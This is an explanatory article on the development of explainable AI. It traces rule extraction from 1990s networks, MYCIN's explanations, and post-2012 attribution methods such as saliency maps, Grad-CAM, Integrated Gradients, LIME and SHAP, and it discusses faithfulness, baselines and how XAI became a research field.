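# Explainable AI since deep learning: how the research field developed and what limits it

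## What it means to explain an AI system, and explanation before 2012

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research that tries to show people how AI systems reach their outputs. Its methods range from highlighting the pixels that influenced an image classifier's output to trying to work out the computation inside a language model. A refused loan applicant may want an explanation to learn what to change, a doctor to decide whether to act on a program's advice, and an engineer to find a bug. The idea goes back to the 1970s, but the field grew large only after 2012, when deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) made the most accurate systems also the hardest to understand. The work has remained difficult because researchers agree only weakly on what counts as a valid explanation, and because newer, more capable systems keep replacing the ones they have learned to explain.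 Many researchers call all or part of this work interpretability, and what that word should mean was later disputed.

### How a neural network turns inputs into an output

A neural network is a calculation on numbers, usually a very long one. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, gives an example small enough to do by hand, with five inputs that are each 0 or 1 and a single output. Craven's inputs have no meaning. Suppose that they are a bank's facts about someone who wants a loan:

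| Input | Weight | This applicant | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a steady job | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Has savings | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Has repaid an earlier loan | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Owns a home | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Has missed a payment | −4 | 1 | −4 |
| Bias (a fixed starting amount) | −9 | always counts | −9 |
| **Total** | | | **−3** |

The network multiplies each input by its weight, then adds the results and the bias. A total above zero means approval. This applicant's total is −3, so the bank refuses.

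Most networks replace the hard cut at zero with a smooth curve. A common choice is the logistic function, which turns a total *t* into the unit's activation, 1/(1 + e^(−t)), a number between 0 and 1. A total of −3 gives an activation of about 0.05. Larger networks place layers of such units, or neurons, between the inputs and the output, and each unit computes the same kind of sum from the activations of the layer before it.

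Training sets the weights by running past cases through the network, measuring the error of each output and adjusting the weights to reduce it. The adjustments use the gradient, which measures how much one quantity changes when each of several others changes very slightly. In training, the quantity is the error and the others are the weights. Suppose the bank's records show that a person with exactly these facts repaid, so the correct output was 1. With a standard measure of error, a small training step then moves the weight for a job from 6 to about 6.1, savings from 4 to about 4.1, the missed payment from −4 to about −3.9 and the bias from −9 to about −8.9. The output rises from 0.047 to 0.068. The other two weights do not change, because their inputs were 0. A procedure called backpropagation carries the same calculation back through many layers, and training repeats it over thousands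 or millions of cases.

Explanation methods often use the gradient differently. They hold the weights fixed and measure how the output would respond to a slight change in each input. At the original weights, the slopes for this applicant are 0.27 for the job, 0.18 for savings, −0.18 for the missed payment and exactly 0 for owning a home. These slopes describe a single point and can mislead about bigger changes. Removing the missed payment raises the output from 0.05 to 0.73, nearly four times the rise that the slope suggests.

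### What an explanation can be, and how it can be false

Because the network has only five inputs, everything it does can be written down. It approves applicants who have a steady job and at least two of the following: savings, a repaid earlier loan, and no missed payment. That rule explains the whole model. An explanation of a single output is narrower, for example that this applicant would have got the loan if she had not missed a payment. She would also have got it if she had repaid an earlier loan. Even with every weight visible, her refusal has two correct explanations, and the arithmetic gives no basis for choosing between them.

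A model whose actual decision rule a person can follow in this way is an interpretable model. The opposite is a black box. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) points out that a model can be a black box either because it is too complicated for anyone to understand or because its owner keeps it secret. The loan network would become a black box if the bank kept its weights secret, whereas ordinary networks are black boxes because of their complexity. Craven noted that networks in the 1990s already had hundreds or thousands of weights, that the effect of one input could depend on the values of others, and that a meaningful concept was often spread over many units, each of which also played a part in other concepts. Such models are usually given a post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure produces after training.

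Suppose the bank keeps its weights secret and hires a firm to explain its decisions, but shows the firm only the applications and the outcomes. Most of the bank's customers who own homes have savings and clean payment records, and most who rent do not. The firm finds that the rule "refuse people who rent" reproduces nearly every decision, so the applicant gets a letter saying that the bank refused her because she does not own a home. That reason is plausible but wrong, because the weight on home ownership is zero. If she bought a house and applied again with everything else the same, the bank would still refuse her.

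Rudin describes a real dispute with this structure. COMPAS is a secret commercial model that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that this conclusion does not follow. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that used only those two could produce the same pattern. Whether COMPAS depends on race is hard to settle because the model is secret.

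Faithfulness and plausibility are the standard names for the two properties that differ in these cases. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, and a plausible one as one that convinces people. The letter to the loan applicant was plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think this may be the worst combination when, for example, a judge relies on the explanation of a prediction about a defendant. They also argue that people can't judge faithfulness by whether an explanation seems sensible, because anyone who knew the model well enough to judge would not have needed the explanation.

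It is also not enough for explanations to help people. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the supposed reasons for its answer. When the answer is right, it highlights random meaningful words, and when the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. The highlights would help users because they would doubt the wrong answers when they saw such silly-looking reasons. But the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model worked.

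Rudin agrees with Jacovi and Goldberg that any explanation simpler than the model must sometimes depart from it, but they disagree about how much faithfulness to demand. Rudin argues that nobody can trust an explanation that is wrong a tenth of the time, and that high-stakes decisions should use an interpretable model from the start. Jacovi and Goldberg would rather measure degrees of faithfulness and decide how much is enough for a given use. They add that a claim to be interpretable by design also needs testing.

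### MYCIN: when the rules were the program

MYCIN, the first well-known program that could explain its conclusions, did not face this problem because it could simply print the rules it had used. Researchers at Stanford developed it in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections, and they wrote its if-then rules from the knowledge of medical experts. Rule 009, for example, was that if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*.

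The facility began as an aid to debugging. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by the project's members, Edward Shortliffe had added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP, and the team realised that an English version would partly justify the program's questions to a doctor. Randall Davis then extended it into two commands, WHY and HOW. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which the program asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. When the doctor types WHY, the program displays Rule 037 in English, separating the conditions already established (the organism's stain, shape and response to oxygen) from the one still open. A second WHY moves one step up the chain of rules, to the rule that needs Rule 037's conclusion. HOW moves down the chain,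 to show how the program established a condition. When asked how it established the stain, the program answers "You said so" and gives the number of the question.

These explanations were faithful to what the program did, and doctors wanted them. The retrospective reports that 200 physicians in a later survey ranked good explanations as the most important requirement for such a program. But even a complete account of what a program did can leave its user unable to tell whether the program was right to do it. William Clancey ran into this problem when he tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules, as he recounts in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*. One rule forbade the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight, because the drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. No one had put that reason into the program, so no command could retrieve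 it. The program also tried competing rules in numerical order, so it sometimes asked one question before another only because of the order in which people had typed the rules in.

### Extracting rules from networks in the 1990s

Neural networks trained on examples had no such rules to print. By the early 1990s they were more accurate than rule-learning programs on some problems, but Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, called a trained network a "black box". They wanted to extract rules like MYCIN's from it. An existing method searched for every combination of inputs sufficient to switch on each unit, but it produced far too many rules. Even with a cap on the search, it produced 322 rules for one network of about 3,000 connections.

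Towell and Shavlik's method grouped connections of similar weight, gave every connection in a group the group's average weight, and deleted the groups that could not affect the result. It then retrained the biases and wrote each unit as a rule of the form "if at least M of these N conditions hold". The loan network's "two of three further things" has this form. Towell and Shavlik tested the method on two tasks in reading DNA, using networks initially wired according to rules from the biological literature. The extracted rules were about as accurate as the networks on new examples. On the training examples, the rules gave the same answer as the network 99% of the time in one task and 93% in the other.

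On the examples the networks got wrong, however, the rules agreed with them only 10% and 31% of the time. These percentages rest on few cases, because the networks made few mistakes on their training examples, but they point to a weakness in the overall agreement scores. Rules and network can agree because both got the task right, so a high score is weak evidence that the rules describe the network. The network's mistakes are a harder test, and they are also what a person checking it would most want explained.

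*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, by Craven and Shavlik, described an algorithm, TREPAN, that queried a network instead of trying to read its weights. TREPAN generated artificial cases, recorded the network's answer to each, and used those answers to grow a decision tree, a branching series of questions that leads to an answer. At each step it expanded the branch with the most room to improve agreement with the network, and it stopped at 15 questions at most so that people could read the tree. For comparison, Craven and Shavlik grew trees directly from the data with a standard algorithm, C4.5.

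| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 tree accuracy | TREPAN tree accuracy | TREPAN tree's agreement with network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Gene promoters (DNA) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN worked well as a way to get an accurate, readable model. Its trees beat the C4.5 trees on every task, though never the networks themselves, which had a single layer of at most 40 units between input and output. As an explanation of the network, a TREPAN tree is open to the objection about the loan letter. Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity, the share of cases on which tree and network give the same answer, but two models can give the same answer for different reasons. TREPAN was one of many such methods. *Extracting Rules from Artificial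 Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (Thrun) proposed another. By 1995 there was enough of this work to review, and *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) did so, warning that networks might never realise their full potential without some ability to explain themselves.

### The 2012 ImageNet result

The networks that took over after 2012 were much larger. ImageNet is a collection of millions of labelled photographs, and from 2010 its organisers ran a yearly contest in sorting pictures into 1,000 categories. An entry could make five guesses per picture, and its error rate was the share of pictures for which all five were wrong. The winning error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 it fell to 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, the organisers report in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*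 (2014). The winning team reached 15.3% with extra training data. Its entry, now known as AlexNet, was the only deep network in the contest that year, according to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019).

The systems that AlexNet beat measured image features that people had designed, although those systems were not lists of rules either. Many computer vision researchers thought that people should design the features. In a new prologue to the reprint of AlexNet's original paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) recall that a leading conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of such networks, because it used a neural network and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. AlexNet learned its features from the training data. It had 650,000 neurons and 60 million weights and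 biases, and it took in each picture as 150,528 numbers. Each of these numbers was the strength of one colour at one point in a photograph, whereas an input in the heart-disease data was a medical fact about a patient. A reader would learn almost nothing from a decision tree that tested such numbers one at a time, however well it copied the network's answers.

Researchers adopted deep networks anyway because they were more accurate. Most entries in 2013 were deep networks, and by 2017 the winning error had fallen to 2.25% and the organisers retired the classification contest, as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) recounts. The 2013 winner, a company called Clarifai, had chosen its network designs with the help of a new technique for visualising what happens inside them.

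## 2013–2017: the first explanation methods for deep networks

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, introduced the technique that Clarifai used. They argued that without understanding how deep networks worked, people could improve them only by trial and error. They also used a simpler method, in which they covered one part of a picture at a time, ran the classifier on each altered picture, and recorded how its output changed. If the score for "dog" drops when a patch covers the dog's face but not when it covers the lawn, the classifier probably relied on the face.

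Covering patches is slow because the network has to run again for each patch position. Most of the explanation methods that followed up to 2017 are also meant to measure how much each part of the input contributed to the output. An input feature is one item of the data given to a model, such as a pixel, a word or an applicant's income, and a feature attribution is a score for each input feature. For images, the scores are usually drawn as a saliency map. The methods differ mainly in what they count as a contribution.

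### Gradient saliency maps

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, replaced the many runs with a single backward pass. Their reasoning starts from a simple model in which the score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixels, so that the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network's score is far more complicated, but near any particular picture a weighted sum approximates it, as a tangent approximates a curve at one point:

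S(I) ≈ w · I + b

Here I is the picture as a list of numbers, S(I) is the network's score for the chosen class, b is a constant, and w is the gradient of the score at that picture. To make the map, a researcher runs the picture through the network, picks a class, and uses backpropagation to compute w, which contains the slope of the score with respect to each number in the picture. Each pixel has three slopes, one per colour, and the map shows the largest absolute value among them. Slightly changing a bright pixel would alter the score a lot.

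Simonyan and colleagues tested the maps in the 2013 ImageNet contest for locating objects. They extended each map's bright region to neighbouring areas of similar colour and drew a box around it. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. That was respectable for a network trained on labels without any boxes, and it beat the 50.0% of their own 2012 entry, which was trained on boxes. The result shows that the bright pixels tend to lie on the object. It is weaker evidence that the maps are faithful, since a faithful map of a network that relied on the background would do badly in this contest.

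The same paper used gradients to generate pictures, a technique now called feature visualisation, which Erhan and colleagues had introduced in 2009. The procedure typically starts from random noise, computes how changing each pixel would affect a chosen neuron's activation, adjusts every pixel slightly to raise that activation, and repeats. Without further constraints, the result is fine-grained noise that activates the neuron, so researchers blur or jitter the picture between steps. *Feature Visualization* (2017) shows recognisable pictures of fur and various balls produced this way. It also shows a neuron that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies, which suggests that single neurons may be the wrong units for understanding a network.

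### Grad-CAM

If a picture contains a cat and a dog, an explanation of the score for "cat" should highlight the cat. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Grad-CAM* that pixel-level gradient maps look nearly the same for both animals. They instead took the gradient at a layer deep inside the network.

Networks for images, including AlexNet, consist largely of convolutional layers. Such a layer passes many small filters over the picture, and each filter produces a grid of activations, called a feature map, that records where its pattern occurs. Filters in the last convolutional layer tend to respond to large patterns such as parts of objects, and their grids still preserve rough positions. Grad-CAM computes the slope of the class score with respect to every activation in each grid Aₖ and averages the slopes within the grid, which gives a weight αₖ for that filter. It then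 adds up the grids:

map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ)

ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose one filter responds to pointed ears and another to flat snouts, with weights of 0.5 and −0.3 for the class "cat". A square with an ear activation of 2 and no snout gets 0.5 × 2 = 1. A square with a snout activation of 3 and no ears gets −0.3 × 3 = −0.9, which ReLU replaces with 0. The resulting values are stretched over the picture to form a heat map that is bright on the cat.

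An earlier method called class activation mapping (CAM) made similar maps, but only for networks with a particular final stage. When VGG-16 was rebuilt and retrained for CAM, its first guess was wrong for 33.4% of ImageNet images, compared with 30.4% for the original. Grad-CAM needs no retraining. Its main drawback is that its maps are coarse, since the last grid in VGG-16 has only 14 × 14 squares. Users can choose an earlier layer, but the maps then separate the classes less well. To add detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the coarse map by a pixel-level one and called the combination Guided Grad-CAM.

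Selvaraju and colleagues ran several user studies, which are experiments that measure what people do or understand when given an explanation. In one, 43 online workers looked at visualisations made from pictures with two kinds of object and had to name the kind each visualisation was meant to show. They were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% with the pixel-level method alone. To check faithfulness, Selvaraju and colleagues compared the maps with the results of covering patches, another way of finding the regions that matter. The rank correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same ordering, was 0.17 for the pixel-level method and 0.25 for Grad-CAM, which is still weak agreement.

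Grad-CAM had a more practical success when researchers used it to examine a classifier they had trained to tell doctors from nurses, using pictures from a search engine. The classifier did worse than expected on new pictures, and the Grad-CAM maps were bright on faces and hair. When the researchers checked the training pictures, they found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses and retrained the model, its accuracy rose from 82% to 90%.

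Selvaraju and colleagues also altered a picture of a dog and a cat so slightly that people would not notice, but the network became almost certain that it showed an airliner. The Grad-CAM maps for the dog and the cat still highlighted the animals, which they counted as robustness. But this also means that a map can convincingly highlight an object for a class to which the network assigns almost no probability.

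### Integrated Gradients

Grad-CAM still relies on slopes at a single point, which can mislead even when a model has only one input. Suppose a lender's score rises steadily from 0 to 1 as an applicant's savings grow from zero to £10,000, then stays at 1. An applicant with £20,000 scores 1, but the slope at that point is 0, so a gradient method gives the savings no credit, even though the applicant would have scored 0 without them.

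Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) used this function to argue against plain gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Real image classifiers have the same problem. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) gradually faded a picture in from black. The network's score for the correct class rose early and then levelled off, so the gradients at the finished picture revealed little about what had raised the score.

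Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, measures slopes along the whole way up. The user first chooses a baseline b, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black picture. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input x, averages the slope for each input feature along the line, and multiplies that average by the distance the feature has moved:

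IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the model's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For the applicant with x = 2 and a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half. The average slope is ½ and the distance from the baseline is 2, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, the applicant's whole score.

The attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline, a property called completeness. Computers approximate the integral with a finite number of steps, and completeness provides a way to check that approximation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the difference in outputs, though a translation system needed up to 1,000.

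They defended the method mostly with axioms, properties that any attribution method ought to have, because they did not trust the available tests. One common test alters the pixels with the highest attributions and measures how far the output falls. But the altered picture may be unlike anything in the training data, and the output may fall for that reason alone. They wrote that no test they could think of distinguished a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or from side effects of altering the data. Under the first axiom, if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get some credit. Under the second, two networks that give the same output for every input must get the same attributions. Plain gradients violate the first axiom, as the savings example shows. Two other methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, violate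 the second.

Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that their axioms singled out Integrated Gradients within a broad class of methods. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later papers found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. They give four other sets of axioms that do single out the method.

Integrated Gradients does not specify which baseline to use, and the choice can change the attribution. If the lender uses a typical applicant with £10,000 in savings as the baseline, so that b = 1, the score is 1 at both ends of the line and the savings now get an attribution of 0. This result and the earlier one are both correct, because the applicant's savings explain why they scored higher than someone with no savings, but they did not score higher than someone with £10,000.

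The effect is easy to miss in images. Because the formula multiplies by the distance from the baseline, a black baseline gives black pixels no credit, even when they make up most of the object, as with a killer whale. Sturmfels and colleagues give a medical example in which the baseline is zero for every measurement. A blood sugar of 0 would then get an attribution of 0, even though it would mean the patient was dying. They compared several replacements for the black picture and found drawbacks in each. A blurred copy, for example, favours fine detail, because smooth areas hardly change when blurred. Averaging over many baselines helps, but someone still has to choose which ones to include.

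Integrated Gradients could still help developers find bugs. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicted whether molecules would act on a given target, and noticed that several atoms had identical attributions even though their neighbours differed. They traced this to a design flaw that made all atoms of the same type with the same kinds of bond contribute identically. They also found that the word "charles" pushed the output towards "yes or no" in a network that sorted questions by the type of answer required.

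### LIME

Computing a model's gradients requires access to its internals, and many models, such as decision trees, have no useful gradients. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), a method meant to work for any classifier. Like TREPAN in the 1990s, LIME needs only the model's outputs for artificial inputs. But while TREPAN tried to copy the whole network with one decision tree, LIME copies the model's behaviour only near a single input, where a much simpler copy may be good enough.

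To explain why a classifier filed an email under "atheism", LIME makes thousands of copies of the email with random words missing and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, in which each word has one weight. Copies that are more like the original count for more in the fit. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where f is the classifier, z is an altered copy and π(z) is that copy's closeness to the original. A limit on the number of words, often ten, keeps the explanation short. For pictures, LIME divides the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels and greys out random patches instead of deleting words. On the computers of 2016, explaining one output of a large image network took about ten minutes.

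Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on classifiers that used at most ten words for any prediction, so they knew which words a correct explanation should include. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. They then applied it to a classifier trained to separate newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, which was right on 94% of held-out posts. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier was right only 57% of the time.

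The paper's best-remembered experiment is about huskies and wolves. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs, in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were right, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without it. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. Then they saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, and answered again.

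| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The result was persuasive because the explanations exposed a flaw that most of the students had missed, and the students drew the right conclusion. But the researchers had made the flaw as simple as they could, and they knew in advance what a good explanation would show. No group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that the sample was small. The experiment shows that LIME can help trained people notice a blatant fault, but it is much harder to tell whether it would reveal a subtle one that nobody had planted.

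LIME's user also has to decide how to divide the input into parts, what to put in place of a missing part, how many copies to make, and how quickly a copy's weight should fall as it becomes less like the original. The division into parts limits what LIME can express. Ribeiro and colleagues note that no set of patches can explain a model that calls a photograph "retro" because all of it is brown. The size of the neighbourhood matters too. Sundararajan and colleagues objected that a neighbourhood might lie entirely within a flat stretch of the model, like savings above £10,000, and then LIME would miss the input's importance just as a gradient does. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) describes several sources of uncertainty in fitting a LIME explanation, which a single list of weights does not show.

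### Shapley values and SHAP

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed replacing LIME's rules of thumb with a result from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley had devised a way to divide a team's winnings among its members when each member's value depends on who else is playing. Several researchers had already applied his formula to models, treating the input features as the players and the output as the winnings.

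Take a lender whose model gives a score of 10 when it has neither of two inputs, 30 with the applicant's income alone, 20 with her debt record alone, and 70 with both. Together the inputs raise the score by 60. How much of that is due to income depends on which input comes first:

| Order | Income adds | Debt record adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 20 | 40 |
| Debt record first | 50 | 10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 35 | 25 |

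The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders, and the two values add up to 60. For a model with any number of inputs, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

where M is the number of inputs, S runs over every set of inputs that does not contain i, and the factorials count the orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

In this example, income adds 20 points on its own and the debt record adds 10. The other 30 appear only when the model has both, and the Shapley values give 15 to each. That is a reasonable way to divide them, but an applicant who sees only "35 and 25" can't tell that half of her gain depended on the combination.

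Lundberg and Lee named their attributions SHAP values. They proved that, among explanations that are a sum with one term per input, only SHAP values have three properties: the terms add up to the model's output, a missing input gets zero, and an input's attribution does not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of inputs. They also showed that six existing methods, including LIME and DeepLIFT, produce explanations of this form, so any of them that gives different values must lack at least one of the properties.

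Suppose that LIME fits its weighted sum to the same four loan scores and halves a copy's weight for each missing input. Income then gets 40 and the debt record 30. If the neighbourhood is so narrow that the copy with both inputs missing hardly counts, they get 50 and 40, which add up to 90, although the score rose by only 60. Lundberg and Lee worked out the weights that make the same kind of fit return the Shapley values, and called the procedure Kernel SHAP. It forces the sum to match the scores for no inputs and for all inputs, 10 and 70 here, and spreads the error over the combinations in between. Kernel SHAP also saves time because it can estimate the values from a sample of the input combinations, while the exact formula needs all of them, which is more than a million for 20 inputs.

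To check whether SHAP values made sense to people, Lundberg and Lee ran two small user studies. In one, 30 people read about a sickness score that was 5 for a patient with either a fever or a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 otherwise. They divided the score of a patient with both between the two symptoms. In the other, 52 people divided a prize among three men whose winnings depended on the best score any of them achieved. People's answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. This is evidence that Shapley's rule is a natural way to share credit when people fully understand the model. The studies did not test whether SHAP's explanations are faithful or useful for a network that nobody understands.

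### What it means to remove an input

In the loan example, the lender's model could run without an applicant's income. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so a program has to fill in a value, and the choice of value affects the result. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) lists zero, the mean, the median, and values drawn at random in several ways. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) treats LIME, Shapley values and many related methods as one family that differ only in how they remove inputs and how they summarise the effects.

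The hardest choice arises when inputs are correlated. Suppose a bank's model gives 100 points to anyone with savings and 0 to everyone else, and does not use home ownership. In the bank's data, half the applicants have both savings and a home, and the other half have neither. The average score is 50. An applicant with savings and a home scores 100, which leaves the 50 points above the average to explain.

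One option is to fill in a missing input from an applicant chosen at random. If the only known input is that this applicant owns a home, the expected score is still 50, so home ownership gets 0 and savings get all 50. The alternative is to fill it in from applicants who match her on the remaining inputs. Everyone in the data who owns a home has savings, so home ownership alone raises the expected score to 100, and each input gets 25. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) calls the results marginal and conditional Shapley values, respectively.

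Both have a serious drawback. Marginal values require running the model on people who own a home and have no savings. The data include no such people, and a complicated model may behave strangely on these cases. Conditional values give credit to an input that the model does not use, which repeats the mistake in the letter that blamed a loan applicant for renting. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values in the conditional way, but they also suggest assuming that inputs are independent to simplify the calculation, which produces the marginal values. Two people can therefore report "SHAP values" for the same output and disagree about whether home ownership mattered.

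Even with an agreed baseline, methods that satisfy good axioms can give different answers. Sundararajan and colleagues compared Integrated Gradients with Shapley values on the function min(x₁, x₂). The baseline was 0 for both inputs, and the actual values were x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. On the straight line between these two points, x₁ is always the smaller number, so only x₁ affects the output, and Integrated Gradients gives it the full credit of 1. The Shapley calculation switches the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time. Neither input raises the output until the other has also been switched, so each gets ½. Sundararajan and colleagues admitted that preferring one answer to the other seemed "somewhat subjective". They objected to Shapley values mainly because the calculation takes a lot of computation for images and uses mixtures of input and baseline that may not resemble anything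 in the training data.

### Which of these methods people still use

Practitioners kept using these methods even after some of the methods had failed tests of faithfulness. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 specialists in language technology between December 2023 and September 2024. Eight had used SHAP, seven LIME, and six gradient-based methods such as Integrated Gradients. One said the methods had helped show why a model accepted or rejected insurance claims. But 11 said the methods they used were not sufficient for their goals.

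In medicine, SHAP is also the most common choice. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) counts 17 user studies that used SHAP and seven that used Grad-CAM. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025), a proposal for adding explanations to safety procedures in Britain's National Health Service, recommends SHAP and LIME for traditional models, and saliency maps, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients for deep networks. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners and found that feature attribution was the most popular kind of method, although those who used it named 16 different techniques.

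These uses mostly involve models that classify an input or predict a number, as the models of 2013 to 2017 did. The specialists who spoke to Dhaini and colleagues said the same methods were infeasible for large language models because those models are too big and complex.

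## 2015–2021: how explainable AI became a research field

Separate groups of researchers developed the explanation methods of 2013 to 2017 and mostly tried them on photographs and short texts. The use of machine learning to make decisions about people gave these groups a common purpose. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) listed programs that approved credit, filtered job applications and predicted for courts whether someone would reoffend.

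Lipton also retold a medical case in which an accurate model would have been dangerous. Researchers had trained it to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and it rated patients with asthma as lower risk. Those patients did die less often, because doctors treated them more aggressively. But if a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would have lost the treatment that was keeping them alive. Testing the model on other patients from the same records would not have exposed the problem, since the pattern held for them too.

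European law added pressure to make AI explainable. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) expected the European Union's new data-protection regulation to give people a "right to explanation" by 2018, although Rudin later pointed out that it was unclear whether such an explanation had to be accurate. Doshi-Velez and Kim also reported that Google Scholar already listed more than 20,000 publications related to interpretability in machine learning from the previous five years, though such a search also picks up papers that only touch on the subject. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, provided government money through a programme it began planning in 2015.

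### Early attempts to define the subject

Lipton found that researchers called models interpretable without defining the word, and that they meant different things by it. Some meant that a person could work through the model's whole calculation in a reasonable time, which Lipton called simulatability. Others meant that each input, weight and step made sense by itself (decomposability), or that the training procedure was understood well enough to guarantee a single solution (algorithmic transparency). A model can have post-hoc explanations, such as saliency maps, without meeting any of these definitions. Lipton compared such explanations to the reasons people give for their decisions, which can be informative even though nobody knows how the brain reached the decision.

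A model can have one of these properties and lack another. Mathematicians understand well how to train a linear model, but nobody can work through one with many thousands of inputs. A compact neural network may be easier to follow. The individual weights of a linear model can also mislead. Lipton noted that a model might link vaccination to a higher or lower risk of flu, depending on whether its inputs also include old age and weak immunity. He therefore rejected the common claim that linear models are always more interpretable than deep networks, and asked researchers to say which property they meant.

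Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted to replace what they called "you'll know it when you see it" with evidence. They argued that many systems need no explanation, either because mistakes do little harm or because long use has shown that the system works. People need explanations when they cannot fully specify what they want from a system, as when a bank wants its loan decisions to be fair but cannot reduce fairness to a formula. Doshi-Velez and Kim then set out three levels at which researchers could test an explanation:

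| Level | Who takes part | A test for the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Real users doing the real task | Do loan officers catch more wrong decisions when they have the explanations? |
| Human-grounded | Ordinary people doing a simpler task | Given an applicant and an explanation, can people predict what the model will decide? |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | How many conditions does the explanation contain? |

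Tests with real users are the slowest and most expensive, but they measure whether an explanation serves its purpose. Counting conditions costs almost nothing, but it is a proxy task, a measurable task used to check whether a method achieves something of value. It only works if earlier experiments have shown that people understand shorter explanations better. Craven and Shavlik had relied on such a proxy in the 1990s when they limited their decision trees to 15 questions. Doshi-Velez and Kim listed the choice of proxies as an open problem. They proposed building a large table of how well each method worked on each real task, to find out which tasks need similar explanations. They admitted that this would be expensive, because every entry would require an experiment in a real application.

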